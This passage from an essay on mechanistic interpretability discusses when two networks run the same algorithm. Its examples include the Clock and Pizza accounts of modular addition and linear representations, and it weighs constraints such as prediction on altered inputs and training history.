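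I think this shows that "the same algorithm" has no sharp boundary, though there can still be clear cases on either side. Sorting 64 papers by insertion can take up to 2,016 comparisons, while sorting them by merging never takes more than 321, whatever anyone calls the two methods. Many claims about a single network don't depend on this boundary. A network either has or lacks an inner state that registers whether the first pair matches, and we can investigate which without deciding when two algorithms are the same. But researchers do need a notion of sameness to claim that two networks learned the same algorithm, and they have disagreed about this for networks that add.

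### Adding with angles

On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1. This is modular addition: we add two numbers, divide by a fixed number called the modulus (here 12), and keep the remainder. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add with a modulus of 113. They showed it 30 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got nearly all the others right as well. After studying its weights and activations, they concluded that it worked as follows:

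1. For each input *a*, the network calculates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which places the number on a circle. The angle *w* is a multiple of 2π/113.
2. It combines these values for the two inputs to get the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*), using the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 if *c* is right.
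4. It adds up the scores for several values of *w* and picks the answer with the highest total.

With only one circle, the right answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. If *w* is 2π/113, the right answer scores 1 and the numbers on either side of it score 0.998. The network used five circles, each with its own value of *w*. Different wrong answers score well on different circles, so when the scores are added, the right answer leads by a wider margin.

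Several kinds of evidence supported this interpretation. The weights and activations had wave-like patterns at a handful of frequencies, and sine and cosine formulas fitted most individual neurons well. The network's output depended almost entirely on ten combinations of activations, two for each circle, and these were close to multiples of the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*). The formulas accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation in each combination. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

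### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this method the Clock and reported that some networks used a different one. The Clock has to multiply a value from one input by a value from the other. Transformers can do this with attention, which controls how much of each input's information the network passes on. Because those amounts depend on the inputs, attention can scale one input's values by another's. Networks trained with the amounts held constant seemed to add in another way, which the paper called the Pizza.

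The Pizza also places both numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. On a clock face, the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so a network can find the sum by finding the line. Midpoints near the centre are harder to tell apart, and the formula for the Pizza's scores therefore has an extra factor:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

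On a 12-hour clock, *w* is 30 degrees. Each pair below adds up to 8, but the Pizza gives 8 a lower score the further apart the two numbers are.

| Inputs | Clock's score for 8 | Pizza's score for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 7 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although 1 and 7 add up to 8 and 2 and 8 add up to 10. With only one circle, the Pizza gives every answer a score of zero for such pairs, so the correct answer doesn't score higher than the others. A network can make up for this with more circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

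Zhong and colleagues tested the formulas on networks with a modulus of 59. They isolated individual circles in a network with constant attention and compared its scores with each formula. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. With only one circle left, the network got 32.8 per cent of sums right and failed completely for certain differences between the inputs. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent right. In a network with ordinary attention, accuracy with one circle didn't depend on the difference between the inputs. As accounts of what a particular circle does, the Clock and the Pizza are rivals, and experiments can favour one of them. (A whole network could still use both on different circles.)

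### One strategy for both

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm. They named it after the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which gives the conditions under which we can identify a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it down to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, the only one on both lists.

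A prime modulus like 59 can't be split into smaller factors in this way. The researchers propose that networks do something similar with numbers that are only nearly equivalent. Suppose a neuron computes cos(2π × 11*a*/66). Its value is exactly 1 when *a* is 0, 6, 12 or any other multiple of 6. If the modulus is 67 instead of 66, the value is 1 when *a* is 0, 0.996 when *a* is 6 and 0.982 when *a* is 12, so the neuron still responds to these numbers in almost the same way. Neurons with other frequencies group the numbers differently, and a network can find the answer by combining several groupings. On this account, the Clock and the Pizza differ only in how they work out which group the answer belongs to.

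The researchers trained networks with one to four layers under a wide range of settings. Many of the networks stayed accurate when the researchers replaced the neurons' values with fitted sine waves. They also proved that, for randomly chosen frequencies, a number that grows only with the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate right answers from wrong ones. The number of frequencies they found in trained networks followed the same pattern.

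Any two algorithms for a task fit the same description if it is vague enough. "Gives the right sum" covers every successful network, including one that has memorised the answers. The abstract algorithm is more specific, because it requires neurons that respond in waves and a way of combining several frequencies, but it rules out little among networks with such neurons. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about groupings holds for any neurons that follow sine waves, and that its proof is simple because they defined the groupings so broadly.

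They also point out that earlier researchers used "algorithm" to mean what part of a network does at one frequency, whereas they use it to mean the whole network's strategy. The Clock and the Pizza can therefore be different algorithms in the earlier sense and the same algorithm in theirs.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping team, does conflict with the 2023 account. It claims that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. The team examined first-layer neurons with the same frequency in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both networks the neurons' values formed a disc, as expected for the Pizza. The team also proved that if each neuron adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*, then under certain assumptions about how the waves line up,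 the values form either a disc or a torus (the surface of a ring), but never the Clock's circle. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the waves lined up in nearly the same way with ordinary attention as with constant attention.

The appendix makes the two kinds of network look less alike than this suggests. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues rate the difference between them as "very strong" on a measure from the 2023 paper, which tests whether the output responds in the same way to small changes in either input. They also found that a few first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention respond directly to the sum, as the Clock requires. The networks called Clocks are probably closer to Pizzas than they seemed in 2023, but I doubt that the remaining differences are negligible. Further measurements could settle this without an agreed definition of "algorithm".

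### Comparing all the networks that an algorithm could describe

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Sun and Toneva also allow for approximate equivalence, which they measure by finding the distance from each implementation of either interpretation to the nearest implementation of the other, and taking the largest of these distances.

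Nobody can list every implementation, so they use a test that works on samples and doesn't require researchers to know the algorithms. The test starts with two networks and makes variants of each by changing parts that have no effect on the behaviour. It then compares the activations of each network with those of its own variant and those of the other network, by measuring how well a linear translation turns one set into the other. Each of *n* rounds makes two such comparisons, and *s* counts how often a network is at least as close to its own variant as to the other network. The score is

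1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

If both networks are always closer to their own variants, *s*/*n* is 2 and the score is 0. If they are closer only half the time, *s*/*n* is 1 and the score is 1, which means the activations don't distinguish the networks.

Sun and Toneva tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 transformers for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high, even though their architectures varied. The average score was 0.43 within the group of four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the test also detected similarity between related algorithms.

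They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences about one person giving something to another. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for these sentences. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier findings, but the families also differ in training data and design, which could make their activations differ even if they used the same algorithm.

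Graded scores avoid the problem with the stacks of exam papers because many small distances can add up to a large one. Merging and inserting can be far apart even if each change of stack size makes little difference. Blass and colleagues noted that they had no natural measure of distance between programs. A later paper with the same main title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), uses such a measure to approach the question.

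The definition doesn't determine how much detail an interpretation should include. Sun and Toneva say that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of abstraction, and that trying to avoid choosing one leads to absurd conclusions about equivalence. By their definition, the Clock and the Pizza are different interpretations, because a circle that gives 1 and 7 a score of zero doesn't implement the Clock. Both could still implement the abstract remainder algorithm, which has more implementations than either. Their mathematical results also imply that similar activations are weaker evidence of equivalence when interpretations are more abstract, because the implementations of an abstract interpretation can differ so much.

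### Fact, interest and convention

Under a given class of translations, whether a description fits a network is a matter of fact at every level of detail. A less detailed description can still be false. "The score for the right answer depends only on the sum" is less detailed than the Pizza formula, but it is false of a circle that follows that formula, because it omits a difference that affects the score.

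Which true description to give depends on people's interests. If researchers want to know why networks of different designs need similar numbers of frequencies, the shared strategy may be enough. If they want to shrink a network by removing some of its circles, they need to know that the Pizza fails for numbers on opposite sides of a circle, even if they prefer the more abstract description.

Whether to call the Clock and the Pizza one algorithm or two is partly a matter of convention. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) makes one such convention precise by defining an algorithm as a set of records of the steps that a program goes through. Under this definition, two differently written programs that return a truth value unchanged express the same algorithm. Someone who adopts another definition can still agree about what each program does. Much of the dispute over whether Shagrir's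 two adding machines perform the same computation also seems to be about definitions rather than what the machines do.

No such convention can reconcile the algorithm that compares both pairs with the one that stores the first object. We could describe both as "an algorithm that solves the puzzle", but that would leave out the intermediate step researchers wanted to explain. If both algorithms fit the same network under unlimited translations, changing the level of detail won't determine which one the network runs.

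## Which constraints could fix the algorithm

Under some translations, the network fits both an algorithm that compares both pairs and one that stores the first object. To say that it runs only the first algorithm, researchers need a reason to reject those translations. Any restriction on translations can reduce the number of algorithms that fit, but if researchers choose one only because they like the result, the remaining algorithm still depends on their choice. A better restriction would follow from something about the network, such as how its layers work, how training shaped it or what its inputs and outputs connect to.

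### Linear maps and other simple maps

Most researchers restrict translation by allowing only linear maps. They often justify this with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent properties of their inputs as directions in activation space. Early evidence came from language models that represent each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "queen" from those for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if a single direction represented gender.

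Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect evidence for and against the linear representation hypothesis in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. One supporting case is a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers tried to read the state of the board from the model's activations with linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict a property. The probes were only 62–75 per cent accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99 per cent accurate at telling "my" pieces from "yours". Someone who had tried only black and white might have concluded that the model stored the board non-linearly.

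However, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and others arrange numbers in a spiral when they add. The circle is a problem for the idea that every property has a single direction, but less of a problem for linear maps, because a circle lies in a plane and a linear map can separate that plane from the rest of the activations. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues said they knew of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable that only a non-linear map could locate. The small recurrent networks they cite are a clearer counterexample. In those networks, the direction of an activation pattern identifies a symbol and the pattern's size gives the symbol's position in the sequence, so two occurrences of the same symbol are stored on one line.

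Even within one model, the evidence for linear structure varies by property and by layer. The relation between a country and its capital can be linear when the relation between a company and its chief executive isn't, apparently because countries and their capitals appear together more often in the training text. Mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to a model's last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

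Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim about linearity to specify a model, a place in it, a property and a set of inputs. If *h*(*x*) is the activation pattern at that place for input *x*, and *y*(*x*) is the true value of the property, the property is linearly represented there if some weights *W* and *b* satisfy

average of ℓ(*W* *h*(*x*) + *b*, *y*(*x*)) ≤ ε

Here ℓ measures the error on one input and ε is the largest average error the researchers accept. They choose the property, the inputs and ε, but the network's weights determine whether the inequality holds. Researchers can therefore discover that a particular variable is linear. If they require linearity of all networks before examining them, that rule is their own choice, and it is too strict for some networks.

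A more flexible rule would prefer simple maps without requiring linear ones, but it would have to weigh simplicity against accuracy. A linear map might match the algorithm on 95 per cent of swaps, for example, while an eight-layer map matches it on all of them. Sutter and colleagues think there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy without the linear restriction.

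A stricter constraint would require each variable to have its own units. One reason to treat units as special is that the network replaces negative numbers with zero in each unit separately, not in mixtures of units. This constraint would remove nearly all the freedom in translation, but it would also imply that the trained puzzle network doesn't compare the pairs, since the researchers found that algorithm only after rotating the activations.

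### Natural groupings of states

Putnam's states of the rock, such as "in *s*₁ or *s*₃", look artificial. Perhaps only natural groupings of physical states can carry a computation. Geiger and colleagues mention this option, citing Godfrey-Smith's *Triviality arguments against functionalism* (2009), but don't adopt it. They point out that this restriction would need a justification beyond control and answers to what-if questions, because an unnatural translation can already provide those.

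For a network, "natural" could mean that the activations in a group are numerically close. This fails for the hand-built network for the puzzle. With inputs of 0 and 1, its first two units hold (0, 0) when the first pair matches, and (1, 0) or (0, 1) when it differs. (1, 0) and (0, 1) are each 1 away from (0, 0), but √2, or about 1.41, away from each other. Going by distance, we would group either of them with (0, 0) before grouping them together. But the later units respond to (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the same way, and we need to group them together to explain the network's answers.

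"Natural" could instead mean that the network responds the same way to all the states in a group. The network then determines the grouping, but calling it "natural" adds nothing, because the evidence for it is how later layers use the states. Someone who believes in objectively natural groupings would deny that observers choose them at all. Chalmers saw no such objective distinction, and it is hard to think of an experiment on a network that would settle the disagreement.

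### Use by later layers

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a network into the layers before a pattern of activations and the layers after it. She proposes three criteria for saying that the pattern represents a property of the input:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
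- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

She imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To support this, the researcher would have to find activations that normally distinguish nouns from verbs, and show that the model judges sentences less accurately without that information. The activations for "waltzes" would also have to make the later layers treat it as a verb.

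Requiring only that a state carry information excludes very little. Even the inputs to the puzzle network carry information about whether the first pair matches, and so does every layer from which we could recover the inputs. The criterion of use also excludes locations where the information makes no difference to the answer. It limits how we can group states too, since two states can't count as the same value if they lead later layers to different answers with everything else held constant.

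But the elaborate maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem can pass a test of use, because a swap under those maps changes the answer exactly as the algorithm requires. To exclude them, we must also require the later layers to combine the swapped value with everything else without the map's help. We can ensure this by allowing only maps that are too weak to do the combining. Lee and colleagues mention that Hewitt and Manning used a linear probe for a similar reason when they looked for grammatical structure in a language model in 2019. They wanted to keep the probe from learning to parse sentences itself. This is a better argument for linear maps than the linear representation hypothesis, because it doesn't assume that networks store everything linearly. However, researchers who use linear maps will miss some variables that a network uses.

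Philosophers disagree about whether the possibility of misrepresentation should be a criterion for representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for identifying a model's beliefs.

The criterion also raises a problem about which algorithm to attribute. Suppose a network matches the algorithm that compares both pairs, except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same and gives the wrong answer. We would like to say the network misrepresents that pair, but a second algorithm, with this exception written into its rule for comparing objects, fits the network perfectly. If the network runs the second algorithm, its inner state is correct. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the first, simpler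 algorithm might still explain more. It might predict more, or the larger system around the network might treat the answer as an error and correct it, which would bring the network closer to the simpler algorithm. Whether such a correction exists wouldn't depend on an observer.

Observers still have some choice in defining the task. Harding stipulates it as a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. *Representation in large language models* objects that criteria tied to one task make claims about representation less general. But once the task is settled, experiments can show whether the network uses a piece of information to perform it.

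### From faces to arrows

Geiger and colleagues think the best reason for restricting translations comes from generalisation. They concede that a perfect translation seems to be enough if we want to explain only a fixed set of answers from one network at one time. But we almost always want more than that. We want to use a small sample of a system's behaviour to predict what it will do in other cases, and we may also want to predict how further training will change it. A task such as summarising texts covers far more cases than any test contains, and may have no clear limits.

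Their example is a child who solves the puzzle with a pair of shapes and a pair of smiling or frowning faces. We explain her success by saying that she compares the shapes, compares the expressions, and then checks whether the two results agree. If this explanation is right, and she can also tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down, she should be able to solve the puzzle with shapes and arrows. She only has to treat "up" and "down" as values of the third and fourth inputs. The variable *B*₂, which recorded whether the faces had the same expression, can then record whether the arrows point the same way, and the last step doesn't change. If she fails, we should conclude that *B*₂ represented at most sameness within a limited domain, and that the original test didn't measure the ability we had in mind.

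The prediction depends on how the child implements the algorithm. When she sees two arrows, her brain has to set whatever corresponds to *B*₂ to the right value. This may well happen if *B*₂ corresponds to a state native to how her brain works, but we have no reason to expect it if *B*₂ can be found only under a translation that has little to do with how her brain works. The argument therefore favours translations that pick out native states. Such translations may often be linear, but they needn't be.

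Geiger and colleagues also suggest why short algorithms might be good guides to new cases. When we propose an algorithm for a task, we look for something compact and general. People and neural networks both seem to compress what they encounter as they learn, so a successful learner may arrive at a similar algorithm. In some networks, a general method gradually replaces memorised answers as the network learns to handle new examples.

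However, success on new inputs can't distinguish between some rival algorithms. All three algorithms for the puzzle would also solve it with arrows if they could take arrows as inputs. Failures can be more informative, because different inner steps may fail on different inputs. Locating a variable inside a network should therefore help us predict when the network will go wrong.

### Predicting when a language model will fail

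Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used five tasks for which earlier research had proposed at least a partial algorithm. In one, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. The proposed algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, then combines the results.

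The researchers used linear maps to locate the algorithm's variables on ordinary inputs. They then altered each task in two ways that shouldn't matter to a general method, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign or adding typing errors. The model still answered most questions correctly, but its accuracy on prices fell from 96 per cent to 91 per cent with the lira sign and to 80 per cent with typing errors.

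To predict whether the model had answered an altered question correctly, they used a method called counterfactual simulation:

1. Run the model on the altered question and record the activations where the variable should be.
2. Copy those activations into runs on ordinary questions that the model answers correctly.
3. Count how often the new answers are the ones that the algorithm would give with the copied value.

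If the copied value works in many runs, the altered question has probably put a normal value in the usual place, and the model is probably using its usual method. Huang and colleagues compared this test with the model's confidence in its answer and with a linear probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked correct answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results for prices were as follows.

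| Method | Ordinary questions | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |

The probe was the best of these methods on ordinary questions, but it had apparently relied on patterns that no longer held after the change. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings, and across all ten its average score was 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. It had less of an advantage where the algorithm was vague. On ordinary questions from a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, it scored 0.785, against 0.810 for the model's confidence. Questions about law and algebra share little except their format, so no detailed algorithm covers the whole test.

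The study also found that in some early layers, swaps worked almost perfectly but the activations predicted failure on altered inputs poorly. The model probably computes those values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that if two locations do about equally well on swaps, researchers might prefer the one that predicts better.

These results are good evidence that prediction can restrict location. They are weaker evidence about translation, because Huang and colleagues used only linear maps and didn't test whether more powerful ones predict worse. Sutter and colleagues' finding that powerful maps failed on unfamiliar names is more direct evidence on that question. Huang and colleagues also didn't compare rival algorithms for the same task, so we don't know how often prediction would decide between them.

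Using prediction as a constraint still requires someone to decide which new inputs count as the same task. A lira sign clearly doesn't change what it means to lie between two numbers, though it is less obvious whether the puzzle about pairs should include pairs of musical notes. But the choice of inputs doesn't determine how well an algorithm predicts the network's answers to them.

### What training selected for

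A network's history might show what its states are for. Shea connects representation to functions that arise through processes such as natural selection and learning, which don't depend on what an observer thinks. Training looks like an especially clear case, because developers write down exactly what it should optimise. But Harding notes that developers often train a model in several stages with different objectives. BERT, for instance, learned to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence follows another before anyone trained it to judge grammar. A state might acquire one function in the first stage and a different one later.

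The training objective is also too coarse to distinguish between algorithms with the same outputs. Gradient descent reduces the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and a network could reach the same loss with any of the three algorithms for the puzzle. Training might still favour one, for instance if that algorithm needs smaller weights and the developers penalise large ones. This would help explain why a network learned that algorithm, but we would have to look inside the network to find out that it did.

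Training does act on inner states, though, and not only on outputs. Suppose that a weight *w* affects an activation *h*, and that *w* affects the loss *L* only through *h*. Gradient descent changes *w* in proportion to

∂*L*/∂*w* = (∂*L*/∂*h*) × (∂*h*/∂*w*)

The factor ∂*L*/∂*h* measures how much the loss would change if *h* changed slightly. If later layers ignore *h*, this factor is zero and the errors don't change *w*. If later layers use *h* to work out whether the two pairs agree, training adjusts *w* in ways that make *h* more useful for that purpose. A state can therefore have a history of selection that we couldn't discover from the objective alone.

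To discover why training preserved *h*, we would have to know what later layers did with it during training. This is the same kind of evidence that Harding's criterion of use requires, but about earlier versions of the network. Training may have preserved *h* because it carried information about whether the first pair matched, or because it carried the identity of the first object. The formula is the same in either case, and nothing in it refers to pairs or objects.

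A network's training history can also point to an algorithm that the network no longer runs. If a network first memorises its examples and later learns a general method, training selected both at different times. An engineer repairing the network needs to know what its states do now, while someone asking whether a state is malfunctioning may need to know what it used to do. Neither of them decides what happened in training, but whether it matters depends on what they want to explain.

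### Links to the environment

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a language model's states can be about the world independently of the meanings people project onto them. They think this requires both the right causal and informational relations to the world and a history of selection that gave the states the function of carrying this information. On their view, a language model can meet both conditions even if it has no body and its only data is text.

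Links to the environment mainly restrict labelling, as on Fresco's long-arm view. Links to a network's inputs and outputs don't settle which of the puzzle's algorithms it runs, but links to its inner states would help more. A state isn't a record of the first object if it varies with whether the first pair matches but stays the same when different objects form the matching pair. To show this, researchers have to choose which state to examine, so they still need a constraint on location and translation.

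### Explanations that suit their users

All these constraints leave some decisions to people. Pragmatists about explanation see nothing wrong with this. Geiger and colleagues say a good explanation suits the goals, interests, limitations and background knowledge of the people who use it. They can therefore accept a permissive definition of implementation and still reject many of the explanations it allows.

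In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) combine a similar view with strong realism. They hold that a network contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour, the "ur-explanation", made up of computations over its learned representations. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values, and not just its outputs, match the network's activations at each layer.

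They nevertheless think that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts the interpreter starts with. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into separate features, have already assumed that the features are linear and that only a few are active at once. The best explanation also depends on what the interpreter needs it for, since guaranteeing that a system is safe may require much more precision than steering it roughly in the right direction.

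Ayonrinde and Jaburi's notion of faithfulness doesn't settle which translations between an algorithm's variables and a network's activations to allow. We need a translation before we can measure how closely the two match, because a variable's values might be "same" and "different", while activations are numbers.

This kind of pragmatism makes explanations interest-relative, not observer-relative. People choose the purpose of a description, but they can't decide whether it serves that purpose. For example, someone may want an algorithm that predicts a model's answers about prices in lira, but the model's actual answers determine whether the predictions are correct.

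If two algorithms fit and researchers exclude one only because the other is more useful to them, they aren't entitled to say that the network runs only the useful one. As with the choice of maps, they can avoid this problem by including the purpose in the claim. For example, they can say that one algorithm predicts the model's mistakes in new currencies better than the other, and whether that is true doesn't depend on who makes the claim.

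### Applying the constraints to circuit *M*\*

Circuit *M*\* is a good test because intuition and the permissive definition disagree about it. *M* is the algorithm that compares both pairs. The translation from *M*\* into *M* uses *D*₁ as the record of the first pair and recovers the record of the second by checking whether *D*₁ equals the final answer, *D*₂.

| Constraint | What it mainly restricts | What people still choose | Does *M*\* run *M*? |
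|---|---|---|---|
| Linear maps | translation | whether to require linearity | no |
| Other simple maps | translation | how to measure simplicity | possibly |
| Natural groupings | grouping | what counts as natural | no, if the groups must be numerically close |
| Use by later parts | location and grouping | the task, and what can be a vehicle | no, if vehicles must be states |
| Prediction on new inputs | location, perhaps translation | which inputs belong to the task | depends on how the new inputs enter |
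| Training history | the functions of states | whether history matters | no, if training had produced the circuit |
| Links to the environment | labelling | where to install the circuit | undecided |

Whether a requirement that maps be simple would exclude the translation depends on how simplicity is measured. The translation is not linear, but its instructions are very short because it only has to check whether two digits are equal. A rule that limited the length of the instructions might therefore allow it.

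The closeness test rejects the translation, as most people expect, but for a poor reason. The values of *D*₁ and *D*₂ that stand for "second pair matches" are (1, 1) and (0, 0), which are further from each other than from the other two combinations. The test would reject the good grouping in the hand-built network for the same reason.

How the circuit uses *D*₁ gives a better reason. *D*₁ carries information about the first pair, but overwriting it never changes the answer, and no part of the circuit checks whether *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal. Geiger and colleagues can still say that *M*\* represents whether the pairs match, because they allow a vehicle to be an operation on the circuit, such as replacing the rule that sets *D*₂. Anyone who thinks a vehicle must be a state of the circuit will disagree. Training history supports the stricter answer, because if *M*\* were a trained network, changes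 in *D*₁ would not affect the loss, so training would not have selected *D*₁ for recording the first pair.

Testing by prediction gives different results in two versions of the example with arrows. In the first, something converts "up" and "down" into 1 and 0 before they reach the circuit, and *M*\* solves the new puzzle as well as *M* does. In the second, a new component compares the arrows and outputs only whether they match. In *M*, we can connect this component to *B*₂ and the last step will work as before. *M*\* has no such place. If we connect the component to *D*₂, the circuit will answer "yes" whenever the arrows match, even if the shapes differ. The claim that *M*\* runs *M* would therefore wrongly lead us to expect that we could add the component easily.

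Some of these answers would change if we gave *M*\* a second output that reports whether the second pair matches by checking whether *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal. The circuit would then use *D*₁, make the comparison that previously existed only in the translation, and represent whether the second pair matches. But the original output would still copy *D*₂, so it would remain a mistake to explain the circuit's answers to the original puzzle by citing that representation.
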